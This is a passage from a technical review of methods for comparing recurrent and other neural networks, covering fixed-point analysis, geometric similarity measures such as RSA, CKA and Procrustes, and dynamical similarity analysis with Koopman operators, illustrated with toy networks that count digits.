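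The evidence for shared dynamics is strongest for the flip-flop task. The sine-wave networks had only one fixed point per frequency, so their graphs could not differ much. In the integration task, all networks had a line of nearly fixed points along which the state recorded the total, but the graphs of these lines clustered by nonlinear function. Vanilla networks integrated along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks integrated along many directions with eigenvalues near 1.

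The method also requires the networks to have equal numbers of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number (less than 10% of the flip-flop population), which removes some of the networks most likely to differ. The graph's weights also depend partly on geometry, since stretching the states would change which way a small random push sends them. The graph describes only what happens under constant input, so it omits how a pulse moves the state from one corner to another.

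### One task, several mechanisms

Other tasks produce more varied dynamics. The simplest example in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) is a two-unit network that starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at one later moment. Among 10,000 trained copies, some settled at a stable fixed point near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it once before their activity died away.

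They then trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks. In one task, interval reproduction, the network receives a "ready" pulse and later a "set" pulse, then must wait for the same interval before responding. Some networks followed one path through their state space during both waits. In these networks, the ready pulse started a countdown from the longest interval, and the set pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. Other networks used separate regions of state space for the two waits. Both kinds were accurate on the trained intervals, but when the set pulse came very late, networks of the first kind responded before it arrived.

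Turner and colleagues classified the networks by reducing each one to a graph. They merged regions of a network's state space that had the same output and the same past and future under each input, much like merging the states of an automaton. Four graphs covered 93% of the interval-reproduction networks. The proportions depended on architecture, and the most common graph in one gated architecture never appeared among the 400 vanilla networks. A classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on trained inputs, so the differences were present on those inputs as well as on unusual ones.

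Turner and colleagues conjecture that the earlier study found so much agreement because its tasks require an informative output at every step, which constrains the state throughout. Their own tasks require one only at the end. Their networks for context-dependent integration differed only in degree, which fits this idea.

Other mechanisms are possible even on the flip-flop and integration tasks. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a standard network, then trained a second one with a penalty whenever its activity could linearly predict the first one's. They excluded the part of the activity that drives the output from this penalty, because two networks that solve the task must share it.

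Linear prediction can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. A new network could contain a complete copy of the standard network's solution along with a lot of irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan show that this activity can push CKA, RSA and linear prediction of the new network from the standard one arbitrarily close to zero. Prediction of the standard network from the new one stays perfect, because the new one contains the copy. As with Q at different gains, a low CKA therefore does not show that two networks solve a task differently.

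When the penalty was in the right direction, the new networks no longer used stable fixed points. In the flip-flop task, the first alternative network had no fixed points that stabilised the eight outputs, and its activity oscillated. In a task that requires remembering an angle, standard networks held the angle on a ring of fixed points, while the alternative network kept it in a rotating pattern. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), the subject of the next section, also separated the alternatives from 40 standard networks with different starting weights.

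The alternative networks usually performed somewhat worse under the trained conditions, although some did better when noise was high, so they are not exact functional copies of the standard networks. They are still evidence that standard networks agree partly because ordinary training favours simple solutions, and not only because of the task. Qian and Pehlevan suggest testing whether harder tasks, or several tasks at once, allow fewer alternative solutions. They connect this question with a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues on measuring and controlling the variety of solutions.

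Training can also produce different internal structures without a special penalty. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several among networks trained on the same task with the same measure of error. Only some features were stable across training runs, and analysing a single network could not have shown which ones.

### Same function, almost any geometry

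The studies above compare networks that training happened to produce. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, instead describe every possible solution for one simple kind of network, which has two layers and no nonlinear function:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, ŷ is the output, and W₁x is the hidden layer's activity. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. But M can stretch the hidden states in any direction, which changes Procrustes distance, RSA and CKA.

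CCA ignores this stretching, but the hidden layer has another freedom that affects CCA too. It can carry information about parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels or ignores it. Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into four classes, which partly overlap:

| Class | What it minimises, besides training error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
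| Least squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

In this table, X contains all the training inputs. "Fixed" means that the hidden states are unique up to a rotation or reflection, so their pairwise dot products are unique. In the first two classes, the hidden states are so loosely constrained that Braun and colleagues could arrange them in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on the training data. Two networks can also have identical hidden states but compute different functions from them in the second layer.

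In simulations, they moved networks at random through each class of solutions. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. Scores between networks from the last two classes stayed constant, but they were below 1 when the networks came from different classes, even if the function was the same. Linear regression scores depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks had the same function.

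Braun and colleagues then asked which requirements would force a network into the classes with a fixed geometry. Requiring good performance on new data does not, and neither does requiring robustness to input noise. Input noise reaches the output through the product W₂W₁, so its effect is the same however that product is split between the two layers.

Robustness to noise in the weights does restore the link. Noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activity, and noise in W₁ is multiplied by W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

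(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant) / 2P

where P is, in this formula only, the number of training examples. The solutions that minimise it are exactly those with the minimum representation norm. As a small example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, the input is 1 and the output must be 1. Weights of 1 and 1 give a sum of squares of 2, but weights of 10 and 0.1 give 100.01. Only the first pair, or the same pair with both signs reversed, is as robust as possible.

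These theorems cover only linear networks, and a full description of the solutions for nonlinear ones isn't feasible. But nonlinear networks have some of the same freedoms. Braun and colleagues retrained a ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits so that its hidden activity formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. They also added hidden units with no outgoing connections, much like Q's third unit. This changed the geometry but not the function, and made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

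Ordinary training from small initial weights tends to produce solutions with small norms, so geometry may be a better guide to function in practice than the full range of possible solutions suggests. Because this tendency comes from training, a comparison that relies on it needs evidence that both networks were trained this way.

In recurrent networks, keeping weights small conflicts with keeping activity small. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) study a linear network that must report a number after a delay τ. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in one persistent direction, which the output reads. The solutions with the least activity instead pass a weak signal along a chain of directions and amplify it just before the output is due. With N units, their total activity can be as low as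 about πτ/N, but this requires strong connections.

Weak activity makes the output sensitive to disturbances. Let x(t) be the activity for an input of 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small push at time t changes the final output. Their dot product must equal 1 throughout the delay, because the current state must always lead to the correct answer. If x is small, q must therefore be large. Adding up the squared sizes over time gives totals E_x and E_q with

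E_x · E_q ≥ τ²

In the low-activity networks, the directions with the most variance were not those with the most influence on the output. A measure that weights directions by variance, as CKA does, would therefore mostly compare activity that has less influence on the output. Nonlinear networks also showed the contrast, storing the memory in stable fixed points when the weight penalty was high but losing those points when the activity penalty dominated.

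### Features that dominate the variance

In ordinary trained networks, a feature's share of the variance can also differ from its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two independent features of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). It output both perfectly on new data. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, even though the output layer used both in the same way.

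RSA therefore gave misleading results. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another. When each network learned several features, networks trained on hard features could look more similar to networks trained on easy features than to others trained on the same hard task.

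Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that networks usually learn easy features before hard ones, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways that are not linearly related.

Their example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1, and is therefore the parity of a two-digit string. One network could use a unit for "only the first digit is 1" and another for "only the second digit is 1", and add them. A second network could use "at least one digit is 1" and "both digits are 1", and subtract. The first gives 00 and 11 the same state and the second gives 01 and 10 the same state, so each discards information that the other keeps. A third network might simply copy the first digit. Over the four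 strings, the scores are these:

| Pair | CKA | Procrustes cosine | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two XOR networks | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Either XOR network and the copying network | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

All three measures rate each XOR network as more similar to the copying network, which cannot compute XOR, than to the other XOR network. The two XOR networks arguably use different algorithms, so a low score between them is reasonable, but their higher scores with the copying network are not evidence of a shared algorithm.

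Ignoring variance and giving every dimension equal weight would not solve the problem. In the network with two features, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on the output, so such a measure would mostly compare dimensions that have no effect. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. They do not conclude that comparing representations is useless, since the easy feature does affect behaviour and the networks that share it have some computation in common. A high score may therefore reflect part of the computation but not the rest.

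An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of what the original step would have produced, so the same computation runs on states that look unrelated to the original ones. Trained networks are unlikely to resemble this, but it shows that the same computation is not guaranteed to have a recognisable geometry.

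### Confounded inputs

High scores can also come from the test inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained others on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position identified the category. These networks classified the altered images perfectly but did little better than chance when the pixel was missing, so they had learned to rely on it.

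In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart. On images with the pixels, the RSA score between the network trained with these pixels and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's geometry. In a similar experiment using a small patch instead of a pixel, a network that relied on the patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys as well as a normally trained network did.

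Dujmović and colleagues chose these positions to produce the effect, which would be unlikely to happen by accident. But they argue that real datasets can have a similar structure because categories form hierarchies. Dogs are closer to cats than to ships in shape, in colour and in texture, so two systems that use different features could arrange the categories in much the same way.

Sequence models can have the same problem. Suppose one network counts ones modulo 4, as Q does, and another counts all digits modulo 4 and represents its count in the same way. If the test strings contain only ones, the two networks' states are identical and every geometric measure gives a perfect score. Their states differ once a string includes a zero. Similarly, the high score in the pixel experiment disappeared when the researchers removed the pixels. Testing on inputs that separate the candidate features can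 expose such a false match, but the experimenter has to think of those features first.

### Benchmarks with known groupings

The case for geometric measures rests mainly on benchmarks, which check whether scores recover something already known about the networks. Ding and colleagues set an early standard in 2021 by testing whether measures track differences in how networks perform, such as their errors on unfamiliar kinds of data. Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CCA and CKA often did poorly. To explain the poor results, Ding and colleagues point to CKA's dependence on the largest components and CCA's insensitivity to stretching. They found that some geometric measures are better than others, not that geometry is uninformative.

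Wu and colleagues tested whether measures could recover families of vision models. They compared 35 models, all trained on the same collection of images, and grouped them by architecture and by whether training used human labels. For each measure, they calculated how far apart the similarity scores within families and between families were:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between)/2)

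Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance of each set of scores. A d′ of 0 means that models from the same family score no higher on average than models from different families. The results were:

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

All the measures separated the families to some extent, RSA and CKA very clearly. Among the measures that map one network onto another, the separation score fell as the permitted mapping became more flexible. The results were similar on brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images, where the task was to match the same visual area across people and tell different areas apart.

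Wu and colleagues also combined the measures by building a network of similarities between models for each measure, then repeatedly strengthening the links that other measures supported. The combined score reached a d′ of 12.42. Part of this gain may come from the procedure, which sharpens clusters by design, but averaging the measures did not achieve the same gain. The combined score also grouped models trained without labels together across architectures, so it reflected more than architecture.

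The two benchmarks rank the measures differently because they test for different properties. Procrustes distance did better than CKA on Ding and colleagues' tests, but CKA was better at identifying the model families in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Sensitivity to family is useful for identifying how a model was built or trained. It can be a fault when comparing algorithms, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues' flip-flop networks differed in geometry by architecture while sharing most of their fixed-point structure. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has no independent record of which vision models share an algorithm, so a high d′ cannot show that a measure detects shared algorithms.

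## Dynamical similarity analysis

Counting fixed points distinguishes P from Q, but the experimenter must be able to start the network in any state and hold its input constant. With most brain recordings that is impossible. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) needs only recorded activity. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed fitting a linear rule of motion to each network's activity and measuring how different the two rules remain after the best rotation or reflection. The method has five steps:

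1. Run both networks and record their states at evenly spaced times.
2. Extend each state with copies of the states that came before it. The number of copies is the number of delays.
3. Keep only the r largest components of these extended states, where r is the rank.
4. For each network, find the r × r matrix that best predicts the next extended state from the current one. Call the matrices A and B.
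5. Search for the orthogonal matrix C that makes ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ as small as possible. The smallest value is the distance.

### The Koopman operator

A trained network's rule is usually nonlinear, so it is not obvious that comparing linear rules is useful. The justification comes from the Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of the state change, where a measurement is any function that assigns a number to each state. One unit's activity is a measurement, and so is the product of two units. If F moves the state forward one step, the Koopman operator K turns a measurement u into its value one step later, as Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) define it in *Beyond DSA*:

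(Ku)(x) = u(F(x))

K is linear even when F is not, because the next value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values.

For example, suppose a system with two variables moves from (x, y) to (0.5x, 0.8y + x²). No matrix acting on x and y alone can produce this update. But if we also track x², which becomes 0.25x² at each step, all three next values are weighted sums of the current three. A 3 × 3 matrix therefore describes the nonlinear system exactly.

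Most nonlinear systems have no such short list that includes the variables of interest. Predicting each new measurement requires adding others, and the exact operator is infinite-dimensional. A set of eigenfunctions, which are measurements that K only multiplies by a number, avoids this problem. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) explains that the operator is naturally finite-dimensional in these coordinates. When every input to Q is a one, the square of its first unit minus the square of its second changes sign at each step, so this difference is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1.

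### Delays and rank

In practice nobody knows which measurements to add. DSA uses earlier states, which are already in the recording. Suppose we record only the first unit of Q at gain 0 during a run of ones. It goes 1, 0, −1, 0 and repeats. After a 0 the next value is sometimes −1 and sometimes 1, so the current value doesn't determine it. With one delay the ambiguity disappears, because the next value is always minus the previous one:

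xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ₋₁

The matrix that moves the pair (xₜ, xₜ₋₁) forward has eigenvalues i and −i, the same as those of the full circle, so one unit was enough to recover them. Takens's theorem, which Ostrow and colleagues rely on, extends this idea to nonlinear systems. With enough delays, a partial recording can reconstruct the whole system up to a smooth change of coordinates.

Delays also enlarge the data. Ten units with 75 delays give several hundred columns, many of them nearly redundant. DSA therefore takes a singular value decomposition of the extended states, keeps the r leading components and scales them to equal variance. This is the whitening step from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). If we stretch the first axis of Q's circle tenfold, the matrix for a quarter turn has entries of −10 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1. Whitening restores the original matrix. If one network's states are an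 invertible linear function of the other's throughout the recording, and r is large enough to keep every component, whitening leaves at most a rotation or reflection between them, which an orthogonal C can undo exactly.

### Why C acts on both sides

Suppose the states of the two networks satisfy x = Cy at every step, and the second network follows yₜ₊₁ = Byₜ. Then

xₜ₊₁ = Cyₜ₊₁ = CByₜ = CBC⁻¹xₜ

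So the first network's matrix must be CBC⁻¹, whose factors apply from right to left. C⁻¹ translates a state of the first network into the second network's coordinates, B moves it forward in time, and C translates the result back.

Ordinary Procrustes alignment would multiply B by C on one side only. This rotates the direction in which each state moves but leaves the state where it was, which can change the dynamics completely. On a run of zeros, Q's states stay still and its matrix is the identity. On a run of ones, its circle makes quarter turns. A one-sided C could undo each quarter turn, so a rotating network would match a stationary one. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a line of stable states, which becomes unstable when the rotation acts on one side. They call the two-sided version Procrustes analysis over vector fields, since a vector field gives each state an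 arrow that shows where it goes next.

Orthogonal matrices preserve the Frobenius norm, so the result obeys the triangle inequality and is a proper distance. There is also an angular version, the arccosine of

tr(AᵀCBC⁻¹) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which ignores the overall size of the two matrices. Unlike ordinary Procrustes distance, neither version has a simple formula for the best C. Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, which levelled off after about 200 steps in their experiments. The search can get stuck at a C that is not the best one. Any C it finds gives a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so a failed search can make similar systems look different but never the reverse.

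### P and Q on a run of ones

When every input is a one, P's matrix is the single number −1, and Q's combines a quarter turn of the circle with −1 for the third unit. We can pad P's matrix with zeros to make it 3 × 3. The best C then matches P's −1 with Q's −1, leaving only the quarter turn. Its matrix has two nonzero entries, each of size 1, so the distance is √2.

The gain has no effect on this result as long as it is above zero, because multiplying the third unit by a constant doesn't change how it moves. At a gain of exactly zero the unit is silent, and the −1 is missing from Q's fitted matrix. The distances are these:

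| Pair | DSA distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q, any gain above 0 | 1.41 | 55° |
| Q at two different gains above 0 | 0 | 0° |
| P and Q at gain 0 | 1.73 | 90° |
| Q at gain 0 and Q at any gain above 0 | 1 | 35° |

DSA places the conjugate pair closer than the non-conjugate pair at every gain, which is a clear improvement on the geometric measures. At gain 2, the ordinary Procrustes angle was smaller between Q and P (27°) than between Q and its gain-0 version (63°), although only the second pair is conjugate.

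However, the conjugate pair in the last row should have a distance of zero. The Koopman operator of Q has the eigenvalue −1 at every gain, because the measurement described earlier changes sign whether or not a unit encodes it. At gain 0, DSA's fit does not include that measurement. More delays would not help, because they add only earlier values of the two circle units, and no weighted sum of those values changes sign at every step.

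The choice of rank matters even more. The two matrices must have the same size, and P's activity has only one component, so a researcher might reasonably choose a rank of 1. The third unit has more variance than either circle unit when the gain is above 0.71, and it is then the component that survives:

| Rank | Distance from P to Q, gain below 0.71 | Distance from P to Q, gain above 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
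| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

DSA gives P and Q a perfect score when the rank is 1 or 2 and the gain is above 0.71. Whitening does not prevent this, because it is applied after the rank limit and equalises only the components that remain.

### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues ran four main tests on systems whose dynamics they knew or had good reason to think they knew. Two tested completeness, meaning that systems with the same dynamics get a distance near zero. The other two tested soundness, meaning that systems with different dynamics do not get a distance near zero.

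| Test | Delays | Rank | Result | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 flip-flop networks | 75 | 100 | distances close to 0 | completeness |
| Three decision models | 100 | 50 | nearly perfect separation | soundness |
| Deformed ring | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.12 | completeness |
| Ring cut into a line | 10 | 100 | near 0 between most lines, almost π/2 for the ring | soundness |

The flip-flop networks had 50 units each and covered four recurrent architectures, two nonlinear functions and two learning rates. All were accurate. Procrustes distance grouped them by architecture and nonlinear function, as in the earlier study of this task by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. The groups mixed under DSA, and a linear classifier could tell them apart barely better than chance.

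How much this supports completeness depends on how similar the networks really were. The earlier study found that their fixed points formed similar graphs, which is weaker than conjugacy. All 240 networks also received the same 64 input sequences, and DSA does not separate a network's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs. A measure that gave every pair a distance of zero would also pass this test.

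The decision models rule out that trivial explanation. In each model, evidence pushes a state towards one of two choices. The first model has two stable states, one per choice. The second has a line attractor, a line of states where activity can rest at any point, so it adds up evidence without losing any over time. The third has one stable state at the centre, so the effect of past evidence slowly fades. Ostrow and colleagues adjusted the inputs to the second and third models until their average trajectories matched those of the first. They simulated 200 noisy trajectories from each of 100 networks per model.

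The models still differ in how they respond to noise. In the line attractor's equations, a random deviation along the line persists, while a deviation in the other direction shrinks to about 37% of its size in one unit of time. In the third model, deviations shrink to 61% and 37%. DSA can detect these rates because it fits individual trajectories. A linear classifier using DSA distances identified the model almost perfectly.

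Procrustes distance failed on the same data, but it was computed only from the averages, which were identical by design. A fairer comparison would have included a geometric measure that uses noise, such as the stochastic shape metrics of Duong and colleagues.

The ring test is the cleanest evidence for completeness. A ring attractor is a closed loop of resting states, which brains can use to track the direction of the head. In the simulated network, a bump of activity travelled around a ring of 100 to 250 neurons. After the simulation, Ostrow and colleagues passed each neuron's activity s through the function

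r = 1/(1 + exp(−βs))

and varied β from 0.1 to 4. This bends the ring into more dimensions, but the function is one-to-one and continuous, so the systems before and after are topologically conjugate by construction. Procrustes distance grew with β, while DSA stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that approximation error may explain why it never reached zero.

In the last test, Ostrow and colleagues removed neurons from one end of the ring, which turns it into a curved line. The ends of the line get closer together as fewer neurons are removed. DSA distances from the most severely cut version stayed near zero until the ring was about 90% of the way to closing, then jumped, although the system was still a line. Ostrow and colleagues had expected noise to make the jump somewhat early, but the early jump means that DSA can rate two lines as being as different as a line and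 a ring.

They also tested which parts of the method are necessary, using two networks with different architectures that both produce sine waves. Full DSA scored the networks as very similar, but neither DSA without the delays nor ordinary Procrustes distance applied to the delayed states did.

DSA can also compare how networks change during training, treating each training epoch as a time step. Ostrow and colleagues applied it to summary statistics from image networks trained with four learning rules. A linear classifier on the DSA distances identified the learning rule with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier in the study that published the data. Accuracy was 81% across a wide range of delays and ranks, so the best result depended somewhat on these settings.

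None of these tests proves that a distance of zero means conjugacy. In the August 2023 preprint, Ostrow and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently accurate fitted model might be topologically equivalent to the original system, and wrote that they "hope to prove this rigorously." The published version states more firmly that DSA quantifies how far two systems are from being conjugate. But the result it cites shows only that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues. Soundness requires the converse, that systems with the same eigenvalues are conjugate. Godara and colleagues later showed that an orthogonal match between operators is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

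### Compositional learning

Most of the original tests of DSA used simulated attractors or networks that had already been trained. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) asked whether DSA also tracks dynamics as a network learns them. They built on Driscoll and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks solve a compound task by combining the dynamics of its parts. For example, one subtask is to compare two signals and remember the stronger one through a delay, another is to choose the weaker one, and the compound task is to remember the weaker one.

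The reference networks learned the compound task freely, while other networks were first trained on some or all of the subtasks. In most of these other networks, Guilhot and colleagues then froze everything except the input weights before training on the compound task, so the networks had to reuse their existing dynamics. The researchers trained 72 networks with varied settings on each training schedule and compared only networks with the same settings.

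If a measure tracks the relevant dynamics, the untrained networks should be furthest from the reference, the partly pretrained ones closer, and the fully pretrained ones closest. Unlike centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance, DSA gave this order. It distinguished networks whose training overlapped completely, partly or not at all, but among those with partial overlap, more overlap did not bring them measurably closer.

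Guilhot and colleagues also compared DSA distances with differences in accuracy, using 3,456 pairs of networks at various stages of training. Networks with more similar dynamics tended to have more similar accuracy, a relationship they did not find for the other two measures. The relationship was weak, explaining 12% of the variance. It is also indirect evidence about algorithms, because models can be equally accurate without running similar algorithms, as P and Q are, since both are always right.

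Guilhot and colleagues also ran a simpler test of robustness to noise. They added two different samples of noise to the same trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. As they repeatedly halved the noise, the DSA score changed by 0.017, compared with 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes distance. They describe DSA's advantage here as very slight. Even that may overstate it, because the three measures have different scales, and a measure that responds weakly to everything will also respond weakly to noise. DSA remained furthest from zero even though the underlying trajectory was identical, and Guilhot and colleagues suggest that it may need additional normalisation. A DSA distance therefore has to be interpreted against a reference value from similar data.

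### Sorting solutions to modular arithmetic

DSA can help sort many trained networks without certifying that any of them run the same algorithm. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* used it on a task similar to that of P and Q. A network receives three numbers one at a time, each 0, 1 or 2, and must report whether their sum is divisible by three. The study trained 90 networks of 100 units, varying the nonlinear function, the speed of the units, the amount of noise and the starting weights.

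Some networks learned a phase code. Their activity cycles continuously, and each input moves it forwards or backwards along the cycle by a nearly constant amount, regardless of when the input arrives. The final position on the cycle gives the sum modulo 3. The training did not specifically favour oscillation.

The study then computed DSA distances between all pairs of networks and used them to draw a map with similar networks close together. Networks that used the phase code occupied their own region, and networks elsewhere used other mechanisms. One had fixed points at the corners of a hexagon, and inputs moved the state around them like the hand of a clock. Others had fixed points arranged in a grid or along a line. Another oscillated quickly and ended in nine clusters instead of three.

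These differences affect whether two networks count as running the same algorithm. The hexagon has six resting states for three remainders, a redundancy much like Q's. The line can work because three such numbers never sum to more than six, so a network can keep a running total without returning to zero. A network that does this should fail on longer sequences, while a phase code could still handle them.

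The DSA map helped select which networks to examine, but the mechanisms were identified by plotting the networks' states and, for the phase code, measuring how each input shifted the cycle. This use of DSA is less ambitious than a pass or fail test but more dependable, because a misleading distance leads only to some wasted inspection.

### fastDSA

Comparing every pair among 240 networks requires 28,680 alignments, and Ostrow and colleagues report that a single comparison took from 30 seconds to a few minutes on a graphics processor. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced fastDSA, a faster version with two changes.

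The first is to choose the rank automatically. Noise produces many small singular values of similar size, so fastDSA sets a threshold based on their median and keeps the components above it. In a test with the three variables of the Lorenz system spread over 128 recorded dimensions, it correctly chose a rank of 3, even with moderate noise. When the two networks need different ranks, fastDSA uses the larger. Behrad and colleagues found that too low a rank quickly increased prediction error, while a slightly high one did little harm. Using the larger rank would prevent the false match between P and Q, because Q needs a rank of 3.

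The second change concerns the search for C. The original method forces C to be exactly orthogonal at every step, which is slow. One version of fastDSA instead minimises

‖A − CBCᵀ‖² + λ‖CᵀC − I‖²

where the second term penalises departures from orthogonality and λ sets its strength. At the end it replaces C with a nearby rotation. Another version, based on an existing method called the landing algorithm, moves in directions that nearly preserve orthogonality and adds a gentle pull back towards it. A third stays on the set of orthogonal matrices throughout.

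Behrad and colleagues tested all three on pairs of matrices, from 2 × 2 to 256 × 256, that were related exactly by an orthogonal matrix, so the true distance was zero. The penalty and landing versions were the fastest, but the penalty version and the third version rarely found a distance below 0.001 for matrices larger than 2 × 2. Behrad and colleagues recommend the landing version as the default because it found distances below 0.001 much more often than the original DSA and became more accurate as the matrices grew.

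These matrices were all symmetric, so they have real eigenvalues and contain no rotation. For symmetric matrices, we can find the DSA distance without a search by sorting the two lists of eigenvalues and comparing them in order. The matrices of recurrent networks are rarely symmetric, and Q's quarter turn isn't. The accuracy results may therefore not carry over to cases where DSA needs a search.

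On the ring tests, fastDSA gave results similar to those of the original DSA and was about 15 times faster. It needed more steps to converge (117 instead of 84 in one case), but each step took much less time. Elsewhere in the paper the speed-up is 100 or 150 times, so "at least ten times faster" is the safest summary. When Behrad and colleagues repeated the test that cuts a ring into a line, the distance began to rise at about 70% of the way to a closed ring, even earlier than in the original study.

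Behrad and colleagues also compared fastDSA with a faster method that uses only eigenvalues. They tested both on two systems that settle at the same resting point and have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. FastDSA separated the systems, while the other method struggled to, and they attribute this to fastDSA's sensitivity to eigenvectors. This explanation is doubtful because, near the resting point, a 45-degree rotation turns one system's linear rule exactly into the other's, and C can be that rotation. The separation must come from something else, such as the nonlinear terms. The two systems are also topologically conjugate near that point, where the simulations began, so a test of conjugacy should have matched them.

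### Delays, rank, noise and sampling

FastDSA does not choose the number of delays, and researchers have used very different values. The original tests used between 4 and 100 delays and ranks between 45 and 1,000. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays, spaced six time steps apart. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reduced each population to at most 15 principal components and used at most 20 delays and a rank of at most twice the number of components.

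Ostrow and colleagues argue that the exact choice of delays and rank is unimportant. When they varied both for ten flip-flop networks, predictions of the next state improved at first and then levelled off. But this sweep measured how well each model predicted its own network, not the distance between models. Two settings can predict equally well and still give different distances. In the example of P and Q at a high gain, rank-1 models predict P perfectly and capture most of Q's variance, but they make P and Q look identical.

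The window the delays cover also determines which changes the fit can detect. In *KoopSTD*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that existing Koopman-based measures can be severely limited when a nonlinear system changes on several timescales at once, and propose separating the timescales before the comparison. Behrad and colleagues chose delays in one experiment with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards good predictions and penalises extra parameters, but they consider it too slow for routine use.

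Noise inside the network can help DSA, as it did with the decision models, because it shows how the network responds to small disturbances. Noise in the recording does not affect the next state and mostly causes error. If we add independent noise with variance 0.25 to each recording of P's state, the best prediction of the next value is −0.8 times the current one instead of −1 times. The noisy recording of P would then be at a distance of 0.2 from a noiseless one. Adding delays reduces this bias because several noisy values together give a better estimate of the state. Behrad and colleagues found that fastDSA still detected the change from line to ring at all four noise levels they tried, including one where the noise was stronger than the signal.

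DSA requires evenly spaced recordings, and the fitted matrix depends on the spacing. If we record P at every second step of a run of ones, its state never appears to change, and its matrix is 1 instead of −1. The distance between this recording and the original is 2, which is more than the distance between P and Q. Two networks that perform the same operations at different speeds can therefore look very different. DSA can also make different networks look alike, because the fit covers only the states that the networks visited and misses differences that appear only on untested inputs.

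Comparing each score with a control is a partial remedy. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* compares groups of neurons with the whole population they came from. It shuffles the time steps of each group ten times and measures how much closer the real group is to the whole population than the shuffled ones are. It then rescales the result so that 0 means no closer than the shuffled groups and 1 is the full population's score. But shuffling destroys almost all temporal structure, so two networks with quite different rules could easily beat this control. A stricter control would use networks known to solve the task in another way, such as the hexagon and phase-code networks.

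## External inputs, transformers and state space models

The DSA distances between P and Q are for a constant input, a run of ones. Sequence models are normally driven systems, meaning that a varying input helps determine each new state. DSA predicts each state from earlier states alone, so it either leaves the input's effect as unexplained noise or wrongly attributes it to the network's own rule.

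### P on random digits

Suppose P reads digits that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, each independent of the rest. Let uₜ be 1 when the digit is a zero and −1 when it is a one. P's state then follows

sₜ = uₜ · sₜ₋₁

The best linear prediction of sₜ from sₜ₋₁ is sₜ₋₁ times the average of sₜsₜ₋₁, because the squared state is always 1. That average equals the average of uₜ, which is zero. Adding more delays doesn't improve the prediction, because the new digit is independent of everything before it. The fitted operator is therefore 0. P's states are a series of fair coin flips, so DSA would give no difference between P and a unit that ignores its input and flips a coin at every step, or between P and a unit that copies the latest digit and remembers nothing.

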